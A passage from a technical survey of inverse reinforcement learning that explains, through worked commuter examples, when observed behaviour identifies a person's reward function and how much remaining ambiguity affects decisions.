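Subtracting gives 0.45v = 4.64, so v = 10.31. Her choices on the platform then imply a reward of 10 for boarding and 9 for the taxi, and the reward for walking is 8 less than the reward for driving. Because nothing she does leads back home, the same constant could be added to the rewards for walking and driving without changing any choice between routes.

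The calculation assumes that the walk has the same reward whether or not the station is open. Cao and colleagues make this assumption in general, because their rewards depend only on the state and the action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the shaped rewards from the previous section (1.5 for walking, 4 for the taxi, and 5 each for driving and boarding) also fit the behaviour during the strikes, provided that a walk to a shut station has a reward of −3. No change of dynamics can rule out potential shaping of this kind, but it affects the ranking of plans only if the discount factor changes too.

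Cao and colleagues caution that two environments can satisfy the condition and still give an observer very little information about the reward. If x had become 51 per cent likely instead of 90, the two equations would still have a single solution, but an error of 0.1 in the second average would shift the estimated worth of x by 5 instead of 0.125. Real estimates always contain some error, so the environments need to differ substantially.

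A deadline can take the place of a second environment, because a person with three steps left faces a different problem from a person with thirty. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators in environments with deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps. How often they take each route always identifies its total reward, up to a constant shared by all routes from the same starting point. Their behaviour identifies the reward of each step only if the routes are varied enough.

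Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour identifies the reward. One condition is that the person can stay put in her starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has at least d + 1 steps. If she instead has to alternate between two groups of states, every route of a given length visits each group at the same moments. Raising all the rewards in one group by 1 then changes the total for each of these routes equally, so her behaviour doesn't reveal the change.

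Randomness in the environment can also prevent behaviour from revealing the reward. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. A person whose reward for one state is 10 higher than for the others can't reach that state more often by choosing differently, so she acts at random, just like someone who values all states equally.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues reached a related result in 2022. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) list it among the proofs that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the reward. They note that these proofs assume that the observer knows the person's policy and that the dynamics keep her moving through all the states. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026)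 credit the same paper, among others, with a rank condition. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, an observer can solve for the weights only if the options differ in as many independent ways as there are weights.

### Choosing among the environments available

In practice the observer has a limited list of environments and can collect only a limited number of demonstrations. Villin and colleagues ask how to allocate the demonstrations among the environments. They assume a softmax demonstrator with a known noise level, whose reward function is a weighted sum of known features with the same weights in every environment.

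For each environment, they compute how strongly the demonstrator's policy responds to small changes in the weights from the curvature of her best return. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights along a direction of high curvature. Her behaviour does not change at all along a direction of zero curvature, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the weights along it. Zero-curvature directions come from potential shaping and from rewards in states she cannot reach. The directions at right angles to them form the environment's identifiable subspace, which is the same whatever her true reward function is.

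In the two-outcome example, the environment with equal chances has zero curvature in the direction that raises x and lowers y by the same amount. Its identifiable subspace is the line along which x and y rise equally. In the environment where x is 90 per cent likely, the identifiable subspace is the line along which x rises nine times as much as y. Together the two lines span the whole plane, so the two records left only one pair.

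How much an observer can learn from an environment depends on the reward function the observer is trying to find. The algorithm therefore starts by cycling through all the environments until its estimate is good enough for the curvature at the estimate to be close to the true curvature. After that, it always requests demonstrations in the environment that offers the most information in the directions where earlier demonstrations have provided the least.

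Villin and colleagues measure success by the worst-case loss over the listed environments, which is the most the person could lose if someone planned for her with the estimated reward function instead of the true one. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, they prove that, with high probability, this loss is at most of the order of

d⋆ × d_U / (n × m),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of dimensions that the listed environments identify between them. The number d⋆ equals d_U times the noise level when the dynamics are deterministic, and can be larger when they are random. This extends to several environments the fast rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for one.

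A longer list of environments lengthens the warm-up but does not affect the rate. An observer who kept cycling through the list would have a weaker guarantee, with the number of environments in place of d_U, because she would keep using demonstrations in environments where there is little left to learn. The proof requires the warm-up to take at most half of the rounds and m to stay below a certain limit.

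For an environment outside the list, the bound on the loss has a second term that more demonstrations do not reduce. This term grows with how much the person's behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment identifies, and with the square of the largest weights the observer will consider. If the list held only the environment with equal chances, a planner for a person who faces a 90 per cent chance of x would need a different list to tell whether the action is worth 8.2 or −6.2 to her.

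In their simulations, Villin and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, grouped them into lists of ten, and collected 100 demonstrations. When the ten environments gave the same information, how the observer chose among them made no difference. The table covers lists whose environments differed from one another about equally and lists in which some were nearly alike and others isolated. It gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments not on the list. The environment-design method in the third row, which Buening and colleagues published in 2024, picks environments where the current estimate is likely to do worst.

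| How the observer used the demonstrations | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferring rewards from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, using all of them mattered far more than how the observer chose among them. Active choice helped when the differences were uneven, because cycling through the environments then did hardly better than copying the demonstrator's behaviour from a single one. Even with active choice, a loss of 12.6 remained after 100 demonstrations in the uneven case.

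Villin and colleagues also tried lists of 100 small mazes with three goals worth different amounts. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached after 100. It often picked mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a softmax demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that the squares without goals are all worth the same to her.

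In both experiments the version with the warm-up, which the proof covers, did no better than the version without it and sometimes did worse. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward function, so nobody can compute it in advance, and the researchers set it at a third of the budget. They take the results to mean that the warm-up is longer than necessary, but no theorem yet covers the version without one.

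### Several imperfect people in one environment

Evidence can also vary because people behave differently in the same environment. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several demonstrators who share a reward function but pursue it with varying skill. For each demonstrator, someone declares a limit on how far her return can fall below the best possible. The admissible set contains the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within her limit.

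Suppose the commuter who takes the train every day has a colleague with the same rewards who takes the bus every day, and we are told that the bus gives her at most 0.1 less reward than the train would. The bus's reward must then lie between T − 0.1 and T, where T is the train's reward. The admissible share of the cube of rewards falls from a third to about 5 per cent.

Adding a demonstrator, like adding any other evidence, never enlarges the set of admissible reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when, under some reward function still in the set, the new demonstrator's shortfall exceeds her declared limit. In the example, a reward function that gives the train 1 and the bus 0 is admissible until the colleague arrives. It is then excluded because it gives her a shortfall of 1, which is more than her limit.

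They also give a condition that is easier to check. It uses the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and the share of her time that the new demonstrator spends outside them. The set shrinks if her declared limit is smaller than that share divided by that number. To prove this, they construct a reward function that gives the same reward to every pair already visited and nothing elsewhere. It fits all the earlier demonstrators perfectly, but under it the new demonstrator loses reward whenever she visits a new pair. If earlier demonstrators had visited 50 pairs and she spent 20 per cent of her time elsewhere, her limit would have to be below 0.004. The threshold is this low partly because the rewards in their setup add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, so most of them are tiny.

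No demonstrator needs to be close to optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks to reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal or nearly optimal, as long as every badly wrong reward function breaks the declared limit of at least one demonstrator. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use some of the portals, and measured how far the best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward function.

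When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall dropped from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty. The shortfall of a maximum-entropy method on the same data dropped from 0.594 to 0.330. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from everyone else's, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. The maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55 because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most demonstrators were taking the long way round.

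They ran a similar test on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to calculating tools. Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than chance.

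These experiments measure the quality of a single reward function, not the size of the admissible set. Kim and colleagues choose the function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be poor, and this choice may account for part of the success. All of their demonstrators also act under the same dynamics. Potential shaping leaves everyone's shortfall unchanged, so any shaped version of the true reward function that respects their scale stays in the set however many demonstrators are added. The shrinking of the set also depends on limits that someone has to declare, and may declare wrongly.

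### Who can arrange the environments

Amin and Singh imagine a psychologist who builds mazes for a mouse, a marketer who changes a website, and an engineer who asks a driver to try several kinds of terrain. Villin and colleagues suggest a robotics laboratory that can vary the mass and friction of objects, and a driving simulator that can vary the road. In such cases, changing the environment is easy, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

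Many of the choices that reveal most about a person's values are made in environments an observer cannot control. No one can give her a different illness, income or home town to see what she does. The observer has to wait for events such as a strike, a new law or a move, which do not arrive in the most informative order. In Villin and colleagues' simulations, cycling through uneven lists of environments left a loss 50 per cent larger than actively choosing environments did, which suggests how much an observer loses by being unable to choose. Natural changes are also often small, as when x goes from 50 to 51 per cent, and then even a large sample supports only a rough estimate.

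Someone who deals with a person repeatedly has more power to vary that person's environment, because her own behaviour is part of it. Bergerault and colleagues study two-player games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds as a softmax demonstrator. The leader might be rangers deciding how often to patrol each part of a reserve, and the follower a poacher. If the patrol policy is fixed, the poacher's choices reveal only his rewards averaged over what the rangers do, as in the two-outcome example, where the choices revealed only an average of x and y.

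They prove that in some games, no method that uses responses to only a single policy can bring the leader's loss below a fixed amount with probability above one half, however many responses it uses. A leader who varies its policy can learn what it needs, and its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions. In the hardest games, no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

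The poacher in this model responds to the current patrol and does not think ahead. A real poacher who knew the rangers were learning from him would have a reason to mislead them, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### Whether the reward function stays the same

Every result in this section requires the reward function to stay the same while the evidence varies. When Kim, Shiragur and colleagues describe a bank that predicts how its customers will react to a changed economy, they assume that the customers' incentives stay the same. Cao and colleagues make the same assumption, and when the two records come from two people with different discount factors, they assume that both people have the same rewards.

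The method assumes that a person's values stay the same across environments, and it can give a precise but wrong answer if they don't. Suppose a person always values y at 1. She also values x at 1 when the two outcomes are equally likely, but in a second environment, where x occurs 90% of the time, she gets used to it and values it at 1.89. Her average is 1 in the first environment and about 1.8 in the second, so the observer concludes that x is worth 2 and y is worth 0. She holds those values in neither environment, and the observer cannot detect the mistake from the two records.

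A third environment could expose it. If x became only 10 per cent likely, the pair (2, 0) would predict an average of 0.2. If the person again valued x at 1, her choices would show an average of 1, and no fixed pair would fit all three records. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for this case, in which no reward function fits both environments. An empty admissible set shows that some assumption is false, but not which one. Her rewards or her noise level may have changed, or she may have misjudged how likely x was.

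An observer therefore wants environments that differ enough to make the equations well conditioned but are similar enough that the person's rewards plausibly stay the same. A one-day strike probably leaves those rewards unchanged but may reveal little about them. Moving to another city would reveal much more, but people often come to want different things after a move. The simulations by Amin and Singh, by Villin and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues cannot show how serious this conflict is, because every simulated demonstrator had a single fixed goal.

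## The view that the remaining ambiguity need not affect the decision

An observer can recommend a route to a commuter without knowing exactly what she values if the same route is best under every reward function that fits her record. Skalse and colleagues make this point about their own theorems, noting that ambiguity does no harm when all the reward functions that fit lead to the same outcome in a given application. On this view, the size of the admissible set matters less than whether one decision is right for all of its members.

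### Ambiguity tolerance

Just as Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f of the reward function, they treat a use as a function g, which turns each reward function into the answer the observer wants, such as the set of optimal policies. The source suffices for the use if, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

With unlimited data, an observer will arrive at some reward function that produces the same data as the true one, but the data do not determine which. If all such functions give the same answer for a particular use, Skalse and colleagues say that the use tolerates the ambiguity of the data source.

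Whether a record of someone's choices is enough depends on the decision it is used for. If a commuter takes the train every day, no reward function that fits her choices ranks the bus or the car above the train. Her record is therefore enough for choosing her usual transport, but not for choosing between the bus and the car on a day without trains.

Because sources and uses are both functions of the reward function, the same condition can compare two sources. For a second source g, it means that f leaves open only reward functions that g also leaves open. This puts sources and uses in an order, with the reward function itself at the top and more ambiguous objects further down, and a source suffices for every use below it.

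If two reward functions produce the same data, any calculation on those data gives the same result for both. Anything an observer computes from a source is therefore at least as ambiguous as the source, so better processing can't make up for a source that is too ambiguous.

The order is only partial, because two sources may each exclude something that the other leaves open. For example, knowing a commuter's Q-function would rule out potential shaping but not successor redistribution, while knowing the exact score she gives every whole trip would rule out redistribution but not all shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone. They add that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, so they suggest gathering data in several environments.

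### Why most sources suffice in the same environment

A softmax demonstrator's behaviour determines her reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Neither changes which actions are optimal in any state, so every reward function that fits her behaviour has the same optimal policies.

Five very different sets of rewards fitted the same percentages for the commuter who can drive to work or walk to the station. Under all five, her best plan is to walk and then board the train, which she does on only about 57 per cent of mornings. An observer can therefore recommend something better than her habits without knowing whether she likes walking.

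If someone always takes the best option, and takes every equally good option at least sometimes, the record of their choices is enough because it is already a list of the optimal actions. The observer could give the same advice by copying it.

Skalse and colleagues note that finding the optimal policy may be too narrow a goal. Learning programs often stop at a good but imperfect policy, so the observer needs a reward function that also ranks imperfect policies correctly. A record of softmax choices is enough for this, because the two changes to the reward function that it cannot rule out don't alter the order of any two policies. A record of perfect choices is not enough, because it doesn't show how bad each mistake would be.

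The main exception they find is noiseless comparisons, in which a person ranks stretches of behaviour without ever making a mistake. Suppose she must choose between a gamble, which leads with equal chance to outcome x or outcome y, and a sure outcome z, and nothing follows. If she ranks x above z and z above y, she might value x at 10, z at 4 and y at 1. The gamble is then worth 5.5 and is the better choice. But she might equally value z at 6, which makes the sure outcome better. Her rankings are the same in both cases. In some environments, rankings of longer stretches reveal the sizes of the rewards, but in others they don't.

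The table applies these results to four sources, assuming unlimited data, a fixed starting point and a fixed discount factor.

| Source | Best policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Best policy after the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of a softmax demonstrator | Suffices | Suffices | Does not suffice |
| Choices of a person who takes all the best options and no others | Suffices | Does not suffice | Does not suffice |
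| Exact scores for every whole trip | Suffices | Suffices | Suffices if no new steps become possible |
| Noiseless rankings of stretches of trips | Fails in some environments | Fails in some environments | Fails in some environments |

### When the dynamics change

The last column of the table shows the main difficulty for this view. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues concerns an observer who learns a reward function under one set of dynamics and uses it under another. For any choice of numbers, one for each state-action pair whose dynamics have changed, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives those pairs exactly the chosen numbers as their average rewards in the new environment.

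Suppose that boarding the train is worth 10 on average when the train is on time nine mornings in ten. If x is the reward for arriving on time and y the reward for arriving late, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 10. If the timetable changes and the train is on time only half the time, boarding is worth 0.5x + 0.5y. That is 0 if x = 12.5 and y = −12.5, but 100 if x = −12.5 and y = 212.5. Both pairs satisfy the original equation, so no amount of data from the old timetable can distinguish them, yet a taxi worth 9 is better than the train under the first pair and worse under the second. The general proof uses the same calculation. Each state-action pair whose outcome probabilities change gives two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These always have a common solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

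The theorem applies to any source that an observer could compute from Q-values, including the choices of perfect and softmax demonstrators. It does not apply to exact scores for whole trips, because redistribution changes the score of a trip on which the train is late.

It also places no limit on the size of the rewards. If punctuality fell only from 90 to 89 per cent, boarding could still become worthless, but only if arriving on time were worth 110 and arriving late −890. A planner who can assume that the two rewards differ by at most 20 knows that the value of boarding has changed by at most 0.2, and that boarding still beats the taxi. So for small changes in the dynamics, a modest assumption about the person's rewards removes most of the problem.

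The theorem's central assumption is that rewards may depend on the next state. If they depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible and the theorem no longer applies. Some potential shaping remains, however, and it can be enough to reverse the advice. The month of strikes that shut the station on half of the mornings is an example. Let b be the reward for boarding. Her ordinary record implies that walking and then boarding is worth 1 more than driving, so

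walking + 0.9b − driving = 1.

During the strikes she can board only half the time, so the advantage of walking falls to 1 − 0.45b. The record does not determine b.

| Rewards that fit her ordinary mornings | Reward for boarding | Advantage of walking, ordinary mornings | Advantage of walking, strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Shaped with potentials 2 and 5 | 5 | 1 | −1.25 |
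| Driving and taxi set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Walking and boarding set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of her choice probabilities | −0.31 | 1 | 1.1 |

Under the original rewards she should drive during the strikes, but under the economists' normalisation, with driving and the taxi as anchor actions, she should walk. The normalisation was a harmless convention in a single environment. Here it falsely implies that driving to work is worth no more to her than standing outside a shut station.

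### What later work on transfer recovers

Researchers have tried to make learned rewards usable in new environments, a goal they call reward transfer. One approach is to collect more varied evidence, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) did. Lazzati and Metelli group their paper with a study of several experts, but say it differs in its method for studying how similar the environments are.

Another approach is to accept a normalisation and study how accurately the chosen reward function can be transferred to another environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) assume a softmax expert in a source environment, and a target environment with records of what happens but no expert. The rewards depend only on state and action and are the same in both environments, but the dynamics, discount factor and noise level may all differ.

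The obvious procedure is to estimate the rewards in the source environment, then plan with them in the target environment. Each stage solves an equation in which an action's value equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. With limited data, the estimates don't satisfy the source equation exactly, and the two-stage procedure carries the leftover error into the rewards it plans with. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together, and prove that this cancels the leading effect of that error on the target estimates. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment still affect both procedures.

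The joint method and the two-stage procedure were both tested on a simulator of sepsis patients with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The expert data had only 2,500 episodes, against 25,000 for the target environment. At the lowest noise level, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method estimated the rewards much worse than the two-stage procedure, with an error of 18.6 against 5.6, yet its policy had the same loss of 0.168.

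These results support the claim that a decision can be insensitive to large errors in the rewards. They are less relevant to ambiguity, because Hao and colleagues choose one reward function from the class in advance, by assigning a reward to giving no treatment, and their guarantees measure loss under that function. Hao and colleagues write that they are not trying to resolve all reward ambiguities. In the commuter's case, even a perfect method of this kind, with the reward for driving fixed in advance, would have her walk to a closed station every other morning.

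### From a yes-or-no test to a worst-case loss

Ambiguity tolerance is all or nothing, and it fails if even one reward function that fits the evidence gives a different answer. Lazzati and Metelli object that the difference may hardly matter. In their example, two reward functions fit the evidence. One assigns options A, B and C the values 1, 0 and 0. If the other assigns them 0.9, 1 and 0, then A is best under the first and B under the second, so ambiguity tolerance fails. But choosing A loses nothing under the first and only 0.1 under the second.

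They therefore define a use by a set of options and a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing option x if r is the true reward function. When the use is planning, L is the gap between the best possible return under r and the return of the chosen policy. They measure the evidence by

the minimum over options x of the maximum over admissible r of L(r, x).

The uninformativeness of the evidence for a given use is the smallest worst-case loss that any decision can guarantee. When it is zero, some option is best under every admissible reward function. More evidence can never raise it, because the worst case then comes from a smaller set of reward functions.

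Lazzati and Metelli suggest that choosing A and B with equal probability is better than always choosing A. This is a slip, because the equal mixture loses 0.5 under the reward function that gives B zero reward. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss chooses B one time in eleven and loses 0.09 under either reward function.

Minimising the worst-case loss can do far better than the common practice of picking any reward function that fits and optimising it. For a commuter who takes the train every day, the all-zero reward function fits, and a planner who picked it would rate the car as highly as the train and might send her by car. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and hers are 1 for the train and 0 for the car, she would then lose the maximum possible. Recommending the train loses nothing under any admissible reward function. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such extreme cases exist for planning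 in general. But they also prove that when the loss behaves like a distance, the robust choice can at best halve the worst-case loss.

The option with the smallest worst-case loss may not be the best one under any candidate reward function. Suppose an observer has narrowed a person's rewards for train, bus and car to two candidates, (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1). The bus is 0.5 worse than the best option under both, while the train and the car are each 1 worse under one of them. A planner who picked either candidate and optimised it would never recommend the bus.

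### An algorithm for comparing two policies

No single simple algorithm finds the robust choice for every use, so Lazzati and Metelli built Rob-ReL for one use, estimating how much a person prefers policy π₁ to policy π₂. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the true difference in return. The evidence may include demonstrations by people who come within a declared margin of the best, rankings of pairs of trips, and rankings of pairs of policies. Each piece of evidence becomes a constraint on the rewards, which must lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm then takes three steps.

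1. It estimates how often each policy visits each state and action by counting visits in recorded trips. For the demonstrations it also explores the environment to learn the dynamics, because how close a demonstrator comes to the best depends on what the best would have been.
2. It searches the admissible set for the reward function that favours π₁ over π₂ the most, with a difference in return of M, and for the one that favours it the least, with a difference of m. It moves the rewards a little in the desired direction, raises a penalty on every constraint they break, and repeats.
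3. It reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and a guaranteed error of (M − m)/2.

An answer x can be wrong by at most the larger of x − m and M − x, so the best answer is the midpoint of m and M, where this maximum error is smallest. The search does not stop at a local optimum that is not global, because the constraints form a convex set and the difference in return is linear in the rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with finite data, the error is with high probability at most the smallest worst-case loss plus a tolerance ε. The number of recorded trips needed grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many trips, and it leaves the smallest worst-case loss unchanged. The proof also requires some reward function to satisfy every constraint by a margin, and the smaller the margin, the more data it takes.

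In an example of the algorithm, an agent drives for five steps on a three-lane road. A ball, a square or a triangle may lie in a lane, and a simulated person, Alice, values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the true value is 0.39. Its evidence is one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trips. After 1,200 rounds it found that the admissible reward functions put her preference between m = −0.62 and M = 1.02, so it reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed maximum error of 0.82. The actual error was 0.19. An arbitrary reward function from the admissible set could have been wrong by 1.64.

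Since m is negative and M is positive, the six pieces of evidence do not establish which policy Alice prefers. A planner choosing between them would still have a reason to steer right, because the worst-case loss is 0.62 for steering right and 1.02 for steering left. The experiment illustrates the method on a problem with only three unknown rewards. It does not test the finite-data guarantee, because Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics.

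These figures also depend on the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If rewards could go up to 10, the admissible set would be larger, and the guaranteed error could grow but not shrink. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume only that the true reward function is in the set. A Bayesian observer would instead minimise the average loss under a prior, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, but the observer's choice would then depend on the prior.

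### Asking only what the decision requires

When the smallest worst-case loss is too large to accept, it can guide the search for more evidence. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier used it this way in work on eliciting rewards published from 2009 to 2011. They measured loss as regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Their planner finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule they called minimax regret. If that regret is too high, the planner asks the person a question about her rewards. It stops when the regret is low enough, even if it has only a loose idea of what the rewards are.

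This can save questions, as in the example of the commuter during the strikes. Suppose the planner must recommend one route for every morning and knows only that boarding is worth between 0 and 10 to her, on a scale where a shut station is worth 0. She could then lose at most 1 by driving and at most 3.5 by walking, so driving is the safer recommendation. Asking whether boarding is worth more than 5 would cut the range in half. If it is, driving is certainly right. If it isn't, she could still lose 1 by driving and 1.25 by walking, so driving is still the safer recommendation and the worst-case loss is the same as before.

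The planner would need only one question if it asked whether boarding is worth more than 2.22, the value at which walking and driving are equally good. If she says yes, the planner recommends driving, and the worst-case loss is zero even though boarding could still be worth anything from 2.22 to 10.

Amin and Singh, who wanted to find the reward function itself, chose the environment guaranteed to remove the most volume from the admissible set. A planner who followed them would ask about 5. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the evidence guaranteed to reduce the worst-case loss the most, which would lead the planner to ask about 2.22. But the answer about 2.22 may be useless for the next decision. If the strikes spread and shut the station on nine mornings in ten, the critical value would fall to 1.23, and a planner who knew only that boarding is worth less than 2.22 would have to ask again.

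When no further evidence is available, an observer can still lower the worst-case loss by assuming more about the person. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone trying to demonstrate safe driving. An observer who assumes that she drives perfectly has a smaller admissible set, and so a lower worst-case loss, than one who assumes only that she comes close. That worst case excludes the loss that follows if she doesn't drive perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli accept this trade as long as the stronger assumption seems realistic enough. The observer has to judge that separately, because the calculation doesn't test the assumption.

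## The view that assumptions about the person, not evidence, do the narrowing

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour reveals nothing about a reward function if the observer assumes no choice model. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. If they are right, the evidence in the earlier examples excluded reward functions only because the observer had already assumed a choice model.

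### What behaviour excludes without a choice model

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a choice model, which they call a planner, as a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The choice model contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A choice model and a reward function are together compatible with a policy if the choice model returns that policy when given that reward function. They also assume the observer knows the person's whole policy and the whole environment, so further watching would add nothing.

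Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward function, some choice model maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a choice model can return that policy whatever the reward function is.

If we ignore ties, the commuter who takes the train every day could rank the train, the bus and the car in six orders. A choice model assigns an option to each order, so there are 3⁶ = 729 choice models and 6 × 729 = 4,374 pairs of an order and a choice model. For any one order, 3⁵ = 243 choice models return the train. Her record therefore excludes two thirds of the pairs but none of the orders, and each order is left with 243 pairs.

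Observing her in new situations doesn't change this. Suppose the trains stop for a day and she takes the bus instead of the car. A policy now specifies an option for each of two situations, which gives six policies and 6⁶ = 46,656 choice models. Each order is compatible with 6⁵ = 7,776 of them. An observer who assumed that she always takes the best available option would infer a single order from the same two records, with train above bus above car. Armstrong and Mindermann add this ambiguity to the two kinds that Amin and Singh distinguished, and they consider it worse than either because experiments cannot necessarily remove it.

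In Bayesian terms, the probability of her behaviour given a reward function is an average over choice models, weighted by how likely each one is, and it is undefined without those weights. If the observer treats all 729 choice models as equally likely whatever her order, she takes the train with probability one third under every order, so observing her choices never changes the odds between the orders. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without a further premise.

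Economists make a related distinction. Rawat and Rust explain that an economist can summarise people's behaviour without assuming they are rational, but has to assume it to infer their preferences, for example to work out whether a tax makes them better off.

### The cost of knowing nothing

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly an adviser could do in this position, using a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the adviser follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

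The bound holds because every reward function has a reverse. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and call that gap M. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, then −R is also a candidate, and under −R the worst policy becomes the best. The regret of the adviser's policy under R is how far its value under R falls below that of the best policy. Its regret under −R is how far its value under R rises above that of the worst policy. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

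For a single choice between two routes with rewards of 1 and −1, M is 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever route is better, and the adviser can't guarantee less. The unanimity rule would forbid every change that matters, as it does when there is no evidence.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists face a similar problem whenever infinitely many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Most people would say a choice model that returns "train" whatever the commuter wants is a poor explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether simplicity could explain this judgment. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

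They begin with three pairs that they call degenerate, all compatible with whatever the person does.

- Her choice model returns her actual policy whatever the reward function is, and her reward function is zero everywhere.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

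So the commuter wants nothing, or wants exactly what she does, or hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

All three degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible explanation of the policy. Running a choice model on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for any compatible pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so none of them is much more complex than the policy.

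A related argument starts with a reward function and choice model that most people would accept, in which the person pursues sensible goals with ordinary human failings. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the choice model reverse the signs back before using them, gives a second pair with the same policy and the opposite values. The second pair needs only a few extra instructions.

Both arguments are formal given a condition on the programming language, which is needed because complexity depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long one. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann require that a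 few basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or putting a minus sign in front of a function, lengthen a program by at most some small number of bits c. Ordinary programming languages appear to meet this condition. Under it, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair in complexity, and every pair is within c bits of its reverse.

These two results do not yet show that simplicity favours the wrong pairs. The usual simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. If c is 10, the prior could favour either the sensible pair or its reverse by that much, depending on small details of the language.

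To show that the sensible pair loses, Armstrong and Mindermann must also claim that it is much more complex than the policy alone. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. One is that a full account of a person's biases has to include a great many numbers. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the strength of that bias for each person and each product.

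They also argue that a person's policy doesn't settle which of her choices are mistakes. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's values would then partly reflect the person giving it. Finally, they cite the long, unsuccessful search for a rule that extracts values from behaviour as evidence that no simple one exists.

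The conjecture is the weakest part of their case. If people do pursue goals in biased ways, the shortest description of their behaviour may refer to those goals and biases, and the sensible pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even so, a preference for simplicity would not reliably pick out the sensible pair, so their negative conclusion does not depend on the whole conjecture.

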